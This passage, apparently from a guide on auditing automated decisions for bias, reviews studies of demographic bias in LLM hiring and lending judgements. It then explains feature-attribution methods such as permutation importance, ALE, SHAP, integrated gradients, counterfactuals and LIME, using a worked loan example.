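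Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still work in more realistic prompts. With simple prompts, gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then kept the instructions against bias but added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated the gap in these three commercial models, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.

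All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting a likely cause, the diversity language from the careers page, from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic signal, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

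These results are good evidence that a model that shows no bias on a short prompt can still show bias on a longer one. They don't establish how large the bias is in real hiring, since most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description.

Researchers can easily swap the name on a résumé without changing anything else, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. A name that suggests race may also suggest social class, so a gap between two names could come from either. *AgentFairBench* (2026) treats its names as a deliberately coarse proxy for this reason. Using several names per group helps separate the effect of one odd name from the effect of the group, but it doesn't separate race from class if most names in a group carry the same class associations.

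Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with three other signals: an explicit label, a dialect and a record of earlier conversations. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage. Names and past conversations usually showed little difference between the races, while dialect and explicit labels often showed one. In 32% of cases, an auditor who relied on a single signal for race would have disagreed with most signals about the direction of the gap.

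In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder trial. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes.

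It is unclear whether these models were reacting to race or to the wording itself, though people who write in the dialect would get different answers either way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain their results. But Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B, one of their smaller models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet had the largest dialect differences of the three, at 4% to 8%. This doesn't rule out a reaction to race, because a model's guess about a user's race is weak evidence of what it represents internally.

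In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models choose between pairs of résumés. When the instructions forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, producing a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed, with seven of the nine models rating at least 94% of the pairs equal, which suggests that most of it was a product of the test.

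Allowing ties has a drawback too, since a model given two identical résumés under different names can call them equal. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models did this every time and, when asked what the request was for, described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. To avoid this, the researchers also made up lists of candidates with different qualifications and rotated the names among them. The models never tied these candidates and rarely described the lists as fairness tests.

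In 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black applicants did get higher ratings, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale. Being first on the list changed rankings by about twice as much as the largest demographic difference, but the data are too noisy to be sure that its effect was larger. These results are strong evidence against a large bias in hiring under these conditions, and weaker evidence against one in lending and triage, where the rankings were less precise. But the prompts were minimal and mostly ran with reasoning turned off, so the results are compatible with the gaps Karvonen and Marks found with longer prompts.

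Differences like these make it hard to rank models by fairness. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten models and found that the tests detected bias but ranked the models differently. On age, two forced-choice tests gave opposite results.

### Word-association tests

A model can avoid prejudiced statements and still associate groups with stereotypes. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for these associations by adapting the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. The adapted version gives the model a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and asks it to put a name such as Ben or Julia next to each one.

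Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the scoring rule:

score = (share of career words paired with the man) + (share of family words paired with the woman) − 1

The score is 1 if a model's answers always match the stereotype, −1 if they always reverse it, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. If the model assigns three of seven career words to Ben and five of seven family words to Julia, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.14. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant associations in the expected direction for 15 of them.

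Apsel and Jones ran those 15 tests again on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The large drop for Claude is more convincing than the one for GPT, because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which differ in more than reasoning. Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, so it may work by triggering what the models learned in safety training.

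Word-association scores are evidence about stereotypes, but they don't by themselves show how a model makes decisions. A model that associates "career" more with Ben than with Julia may still treat their résumés alike. An employer studying hiring decisions would learn more from a paired test on résumés.

### Indirect influence through proxies

Removing names from applications does not remove all information about an applicant's group. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés that listed the same language and differed only in a paragraph about activities and interests. Models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time overall, always when the paragraph was explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the hints were faint. But the background changed the scores the models gave by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model may be able to infer a protected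 attribute without using it much.

Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by adding membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates from historically Black institutions such as Howard University over those from universities such as Georgetown. University affiliation can also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern of internal activity that tracked race in unrelated prompts. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

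These tests work when the investigator already suspects a particular proxy. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, developed a method for cases where she doesn't know which features to suspect. It alters all the other features just enough that nobody can predict the protected attribute from them, then runs the unchanged system on the altered data. The influence of the attribute is the resulting loss of accuracy:

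influence = accuracy on original data − accuracy on altered data

To check whether the attribute is still predictable, Adler and colleagues use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the groups' error rates. With two groups, a rate of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than coin tosses.

In the loan model, guessing that everyone in postcode A belongs to group X and everyone else to group Y is wrong for 20% of each group. Income and debt don't help predict group, so only postcode needs to change. The method moves 30% of group X out of postcode A and 30% of group Y into it, so that half of each group lives there, the midpoint between their original shares. The lender then approves 25% of each group. Half of the people who moved have high income, so 15% of decisions change. If the auditor measures accuracy against the lender's original decisions, it falls from 100% to 85%, so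 the influence of group is 0.15, even though group is not one of the lender's inputs.

The measured influence depends on what the auditor compares the lender's predictions with. If the auditor uses actual repayment, and repayment depends only on income, altering the postcodes changes which high earners get loans. On average, though, the lender's predictions are no worse, so the measured influence is zero. The method would then miss a lender whose use of postcode is hardest to justify, because postcode excludes people without helping to predict repayment.

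In 2016, Datta and colleagues proposed an alternative called quantitative input influence. It replaces a feature's values with random draws and measures how much a chosen quantity changes. For the loan model, the quantity could be the 30-point gap in approval rates. Drawing everyone's postcode at random closes the gap, while drawing income at random leaves it at 30 points, so the gap comes from postcode.

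Random draws are simpler, but they change the postcode for half of all applicants, compared with 30% under the other method, and they erase any legitimate information the postcode carries. Adler and colleagues also report that feature rankings from quantitative input influence generally do not show which features are proxies for others, although some versions can detect proxies. Their own method alters one feature at a time, so two features that separately reveal nothing about group could still reveal it in combination.

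## Measuring how much each input matters

A paired test measures the effect of one attribute the investigator has chosen in advance. The methods in this section give every feature a number or a curve, so she can see which features a system relies on without first suspecting a particular one. Most of them need only query access and a sample of records. They measure different things and can rank the same features differently.

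### Permutation importance

To measure permutation importance, the investigator shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's postcode, for example. She then runs the unchanged model on the shuffled data and records how much its average error rises:

importance of j = average error with column j shuffled − average error on the original data

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works on any model.

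For the loan model, she might count any change from the lender's original decision as an error. Shuffling postcodes gives half of the applicants a different postcode. Decisions change for the half of those who have high income, or 25% of all applicants, so postcode's importance is 0.25. Income also scores 0.25, and debt scores 0. If she measures errors against actual repayment instead, permutation importance can miss the influence of a postcode that doesn't predict repayment, as Adler and colleagues' measure of indirect influence can.

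Two models can predict equally well and rely on different features. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore calculate the range of a feature's importance across every model of a chosen type that predicts well. They apply this method to criminal records from Broward County to study reliance on race and sex, and suggest that the range can reveal something about a proprietary model nobody can inspect. This holds only if the proprietary model resembles the models used to calculate the range.

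Correlated features cause a more serious problem. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula with ten features and known coefficients. Five had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models gave the correct order. In a smaller test, only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome. The forest learned this where it had data, but its predictions also varied with the second feature, mostly for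 combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, so shuffling that feature produced errors.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) restrict the shuffling. They predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that can't be predicted, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the range of the data. They tested this on Boston house prices with a linear regression that included products of features. Unrestricted shuffling gave the zoning variable an importance of about 220, the highest of any feature, while restricted shuffling gave it 0.72.

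Restricted importance measures only what a feature adds beyond the others. In the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers the true restricted importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033, even though the formula doesn't change. So two nearly identical features can both look unimportant in a model that relies heavily on the pair, and an auditor looking for a proxy could overlook them.

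### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

An importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence plot does. The investigator sets the feature to one value for every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, other features of record i)

In the loan model, the average score is 0.3 when every applicant's postcode is set to somewhere outside A and 0.5 when it is set to A, so postcode has an average effect of 0.2. This averages an effect of 0.4 for applicants with high income and 0 for the rest. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots would show this split because they draw a separate line for each record, which is why the ICO recommends using them alongside partial dependence plots.

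Partial dependence has the same problem with correlated features as permutation importance. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows this with a decision tree fitted to 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with outcomes equal to x₁ + x₂². Calculating partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 means pairing 0.2 with every value of x₂ in the data, including values near 1. The data contained no such pairs, and the tree overestimated their outcomes, so the plotted curve was far too high.

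Averaging only over records whose x₁ really is close to 0.2 would avoid the extrapolation. But those records also have low values of x₂, so the curve for x₁ would mix the effects of both features. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), avoids both problems by averaging small changes:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, calculate the model's output with the feature at the top of the interval and at the bottom, leaving the other features alone, and subtract.
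3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Each record moves only a short distance, so it stays near real data. The subtraction also removes the other feature's contribution. For x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term is the same in both outputs and cancels, leaving the correct straight line for x₁. The method also requires less computation, since it needs two model outputs per record, while partial dependence needs one per record for every point on the curve.

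The investigator must choose the intervals. The ICO warns that very narrow ones give unstable estimates and very wide ones hide the model's complexity. Interactions also remain a problem. In the loan model, ALE gives postcode the same average effect of 0.2. For a model that multiplies two positively correlated features, centred on zero, partial dependence gives a flat line for each, while ALE gives a U-shaped curve. Apley says it is unclear which is more meaningful, and advises against reading single-feature effects on their own when interactions are strong. ALE curves are also hard to convert into importance scores. Borgonovo and colleagues built two such scores, and neither recovered the true importances in the simulation with correlated features.

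### Shapley values

Someone explaining a single decision needs to divide one output among the features. The economist Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and researchers apply it to models by treating features as players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

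φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is equivalent to switching the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, recording the change when feature i switches, and averaging over all possible orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set them out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

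- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

In the loan model, the axioms determine how much each feature contributes to a change in score. For an applicant with I, L and P all equal to 1, the score rises from 0.1 at the all-zeros baseline to 0.9. The extra 0.8 consists of 0.3 from income, 0.1 from low debt, and 0.4 that requires both income and postcode. Additivity allows each part to be divided separately. The dummy axiom gives a share of each part only to the features involved in it, and symmetry splits the 0.4 equally between income and postcode. Income therefore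 gets 0.5, low debt 0.1 and postcode 0.2.

The baseline can also be the whole population. Then v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The average score is 0.4, so there is only 0.5 to divide among the features, and the attributions become 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15.

| Applicant | Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Actual score |
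|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1, L = 1, P = 1 | All zeros | 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.9 |
| I = 1, L = 1, P = 1 | Population | 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0.9 |
| I = 0, L = 1, P = 1 | Population | 0.4 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.2 |

Both sets of attributions for the first applicant are correct, but one compares her with somebody who has none of the three advantages and the other with an average applicant. If the baseline were somebody with the same income and debt but outside postcode A, postcode would get the full 0.4 and the other features would get zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline along with the numbers.

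The applicant in the last row has low income, so moving out of postcode A would leave her score at 0.2, yet postcode still gets +0.05. If postcode switches before income, the average score rises by 0.1, because half of the population has high income and benefits from the postcode. If it switches after income, the average does not change. The Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0. The applicant would be wrong to read +0.05 as the effect of her address on her own score.

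Low debt never changes a decision, but it gets a positive attribution in every row because these attributions divide the score. If they instead divide the first applicant's decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the all-zero baseline gives income and postcode 0.5 each and low debt 0.

### SHAP and the features left out

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used framework for estimating these values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain an output as a baseline plus one number per feature, and that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form that meets three conditions. The baseline and the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least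 as much as before in every combination of features.

They also compared SHAP with people's intuitions about simple models. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only fever or only cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. People's division of credit agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two other methods. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom +1, although removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. So an attribution can match people's sense of fair credit and still be misleading about what would happen if a feature changed.

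Exact calculation requires a value for each of 2ᵈ sets of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP uses a sample instead:

1. Pick random sets of features to keep.
2. Replace the other features with values from background data and run the model.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which features were kept. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

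The regression gives more weight to very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five. LIME fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb. TreeSHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as one feature. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that splitting a categorical variable into yes-or-no columns, a common way to prepare data, violates the Shapley axioms.

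The most disputed choice in Kernel SHAP is how to replace the missing features in the second step. Independent replacement draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the kept values, while conditional replacement draws them only from people who share the kept values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but suggest independent replacement as an approximation because it is much easier to calculate. Both give the same SHAP values when the features are independent, as income, debt and postcode are in the loan model.

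They differ once the auditor adds group as a fourth feature, which the lender never sees. For the applicant with I, L and P all equal to 1, the population attributions become:

| Replacement | Applicant's group | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | X or Y | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Conditional | X | +0.31 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Conditional | Y | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.04 |

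Independent replacement correctly gives group no credit, because the lender does not use it, but the auditor has to learn from another source that postcode is a proxy for group. Conditional replacement gives group some credit because group carries information about postcode. This alerts the auditor to the connection, but she can't tell from a non-zero value whether the lender used group directly or relied on a proxy. Conditional replacement also produces different explanations for two applicants with identical inputs and scores but different groups.

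*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in a linear model trained on real data to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because body mass index correlates with features the model did use. The researchers suggest that this effect could help detect reliance on an excluded sensitive attribute, but note that simpler correlation checks can also find proxies.

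Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, with independent replacement suited to studying the model and conditional replacement to studying the world through the model. In their test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the population average one by one. Predicted risk of default fell far more with the independent ranking. But for a linear model, an independent Shapley value is by definition the change from setting that feature to its average, so this result was almost inevitable. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

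Each choice has a drawback. Conditional replacement requires estimates of how the missing features depend on the kept ones, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a disadvantage. Independent replacement creates the same unrealistic inputs as shuffling. In the house-price regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house whose property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448, though the house's predicted value was 6.0 and the average is about 22.5. One of the predictions used to calculate that SHAP value was a price of −1,000. A random forest and a neural network trained on the same data were much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on how the model extrapolates.

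### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, suit neural networks with thousands of inputs, such as pixels. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the loan model with an all-zero baseline, the sensitivity to income at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is 0.3 + 0.4α, which averages 0.5. The sensitivity to postcode is 0.4α, which averages 0.2. These match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. For f = x₁²x₂ with both features at 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients give 2/3 and 1/3, while Shapley values give 1/2 each.

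The attributions add up to the change in output, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. If the baseline is a black image, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get zero attribution even if the network relies on them.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations tell a rejected applicant what would have to change for her to get the loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 as a search for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

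find x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) giving the desired decision

The applicant with low income in postcode A would need to change only her income, from low to high, to get a different decision. Knowing this is more useful to her than the Shapley values, which gave her postcode +0.05. An applicant with low income outside postcode A would have to change both income and postcode.

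Often several answers are about equally good. Suppose the lender lowered its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5. An applicant with high income, high debt and the wrong postcode scores 0.4, and could get the loan either by reducing her debt or by moving. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance formula weighs debt against address, and the model doesn't determine that weighting. A lender that always reported the debt option would be truthful but would hide its use of postcode.

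Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger or being born somewhere else. The ICO suggests including features that people can act on, so that the explanation offers practical options. A developer can restrict the search to those features, but in an audit this can hide discrimination. If the smallest change that would reverse a decision is a change of race, a search that leaves out race will either find nothing or recommend some larger change. An auditor should therefore search over all features, even though an applicant needs only the ones she can change.

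A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if some inputs changed and everything else stayed fixed. In practice, an applicant who moves to postcode A might also take a new job with a lower income, and the lender might have changed its model by the time she reapplies.

### Words and passages as features

For a language model, the features are the words or passages in the prompt, and the output is a whole text. Researchers who want to know which retrieved document an answer came from call this context attribution. The simplest approach removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same response:

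score of passage i = log P(response | full prompt) − log P(response | prompt without passage i)

This requires the model's probabilities, which not every company provides, and one run of the model per passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates these scores with a proven guarantee, provided the model has a property called stability. The evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards.

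Removing one passage at a time can miss duplicated information. If two documents both contain the answer, removing either one changes little, so both score close to zero. Shapley values would split the credit between them, but they take a lot of computation because a prompt of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ subsets. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models reading financial text, lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. *TokenShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by calculating values for single tokens with a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up stored pieces of text similar to the current one. These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, but that model may not behave like the language model.

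*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common ways to check such scores by removing more text. The first tests whether removing the highest-ranked passages lowers the probability of the response the most. The second tests whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different combinations of passages. Both checks measure influence on the response, so a passage can fully support an answer and still score near zero if the model would have given that answer without the passage.

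Language models generate each word from both the prompt and the words they have already generated, so a figure in the prompt may affect the conclusion through an intermediate calculation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that existing methods add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated word, so they miss influence that passes through earlier words of the response. Its method, CAGE, links the prompt and each generated word to later words in a graph, then adds up the influence along every path back to the prompt.

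## Simple models that imitate one decision

Many simple models can imitate a complicated system for inputs close to one particular case, though few can imitate it everywhere. A simple model used only near one case is called a local surrogate. The investigator bases her explanation on the surrogate, usually on its coefficients, and the explanation can change a lot depending on which inputs she counts as close.

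### How LIME works

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. It has six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make variants of the input by removing random parts. For an image, this means greying out patches.
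3. Query the system on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few terms that predicts the system's outputs from which parts are present.
6. Read the coefficients as the explanation.

The fifth step looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the system, the sum runs over the variants z, and π(z) is the weight of each variant. The first term is the weighted squared difference between the system and the surrogate, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, which simply caps the number of features. Finding the best K exactly takes too much computation, so they pick K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of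 those features.

The usual weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/2ν²)

where D is the distance between the original input x and the variant, and ν is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small ν, only variants very close to the original count.

One classifier explained with LIME sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on such words, which its accuracy score didn't reveal.

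Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words to classify any review. LIME's ten-word explanations included over 90% of the words these models used. This result is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models, but the experiment didn't test whether the coefficients are the right size. LIME also can't explain some kinds of behaviour. For example, no list of image patches can explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

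### The width of the neighbourhood

For the loan applicant with I, L and P all equal to 1, each variant keeps some of these values and switches the others to 0. Suppose that, after weighting, each feature keeps its value with probability q, independently of the others. The postcode coefficient is the average score of variants that keep her postcode minus the average score of those that don't. Postcode adds 0.4 to the score, but only in variants that also keep her high income, so the coefficient is 0.4q. By the same reasoning, the income coefficient is 0.3 + 0.4q, and the coefficient for low debt is 0.1 for any q.

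| q | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| close to 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

All three rows correctly describe the same decision, made by the same formula. In a narrow neighbourhood, nearly every variant has high income, so the postcode coefficient approaches 0.4, which is what the applicant would lose by moving away. In a wide neighbourhood, half of the variants have low income and get nothing from the postcode, so the coefficient falls towards 0.2. A report that "postcode counts for 0.2" is incomplete without the width of the neighbourhood, because the coefficient depends on it.

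If the variants take each of a feature's two values equally often before weighting, then q = 1/(1 + e^(−1/(2ν²))). Descriptions of LIME's default width ν for d features differ slightly. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives √(0.75d), while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives 0.75√d. For the loan model, both widths give a postcode coefficient of 0.22 or 0.23. With 30 features, both give a q of about 0.51, so the weighting has little effect.

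Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local". Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend wide neighbourhoods, because coefficients shrink towards zero in very narrow ones and can behave erratically at intermediate widths. They shrink because nearly all the weight falls on unchanged copies of the input. This leaves the regression with almost nothing to compare, so the limit of 0.4, though correct in theory, is hard to reach in practice.

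The last column of the table shows another weakness. At q = 0.5, the surrogate gives the applicant 0.80, although her real score is 0.90. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, corrects this with the same regression. Lundberg and Lee drop the complexity penalty and use the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where s is the number of features the variant keeps and C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the system exactly at the baseline and at the applicant herself. There is no width to choose. With an all-zero baseline, Kernel SHAP gives the same coefficients as LIME at q = 0.5. They agree only because the loan model never combines more than two features.

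### Why explanations of the same decision differ

Some of the variation between runs is random. If an investigator draws 100 random variants of the loan applicant at q = 0.5, the postcode coefficient will fall between about 0.16 and 0.24 in 95% of runs. With 5,000 variants, the range narrows to 0.19–0.21. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of variants grows. Narrow neighbourhoods need many more variants because most of the sample gets very little weight.

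More queries can't remove the variation caused by LIME's settings. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a simplified LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that the model ignored. LIME correctly gave those eight features coefficients of about zero. But at a width of 1, it gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero.

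In LIME's standard software for tables, the width doesn't have this effect on linear models, but another setting does. The software divides each numerical feature into ranges, four by default, and records only whether a variant falls in the same range as the applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that for a linear model

coefficient = slope × (mean in the applicant's range − average of the means in the other ranges)

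Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the applicant's value is 1. With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The mean of her range is 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The mean of her range is 0 and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. When the researchers ran LIME on a linear model with ten such features, changing from four ranges to five reduced all ten coefficients to nearly zero.

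Using ranges also means that two applicants in the same ranges get the same explanation even if the system scores them differently, and two almost identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. For nonlinear models, the width affects explanations in the standard software too. In a test on wine data, the sign of one coefficient changed with the width, so a user could conclude that the feature raised the output or lowered it, depending on the width used.

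The software samples each feature without regard to its correlations with the others, so it creates impossible combinations, as unrestricted shuffling does. The system's outputs on these inputs affect the explanation, so a developer could exploit them to conceal the use of a protected attribute.

### More flexible surrogates

To make surrogates more accurate, Shrestha and colleagues recently replaced the linear model with a piecewise-linear one, whose slope can change at chosen points. They also draw variants directly from a ball around the case instead of sampling widely and giving distant variants less weight. Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six widths, the method's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but uses a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement probably comes from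 the sampling. The test points also came from the ball, which favours the two methods that train on such points.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, used a neural decision tree to imitate a neural network on eight datasets, and measured stability as well as fidelity. A neural decision tree replaces each yes-or-no split of an ordinary tree with a gradual one, and training then adjusts all the splits together. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs for nearby inputs that the surrogate reproduces. Stability is the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, and equals 1 if every run gives the features the same relative importance.

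| Dataset | Linear: fidelity | Linear: stability | Ordinary tree: fidelity | Ordinary tree: stability | Neural tree: fidelity | Neural tree: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.994 | 0.777 | 0.997 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.980 | 0.440 | 0.961 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.506 | 0.996 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

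The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, but lower stability on all eight. On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time but reproduced less than a third of the variation, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust an explanation. An ordinary tree achieved most of the neural tree's improvement in fidelity on that dataset with no loss of stability. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate was the best of the three.

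Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that lower stability is not a defect, because more varied explanations improve the chance of finding the most faithful one. That might help a researcher who runs the method many times and compares the results, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one explanation.

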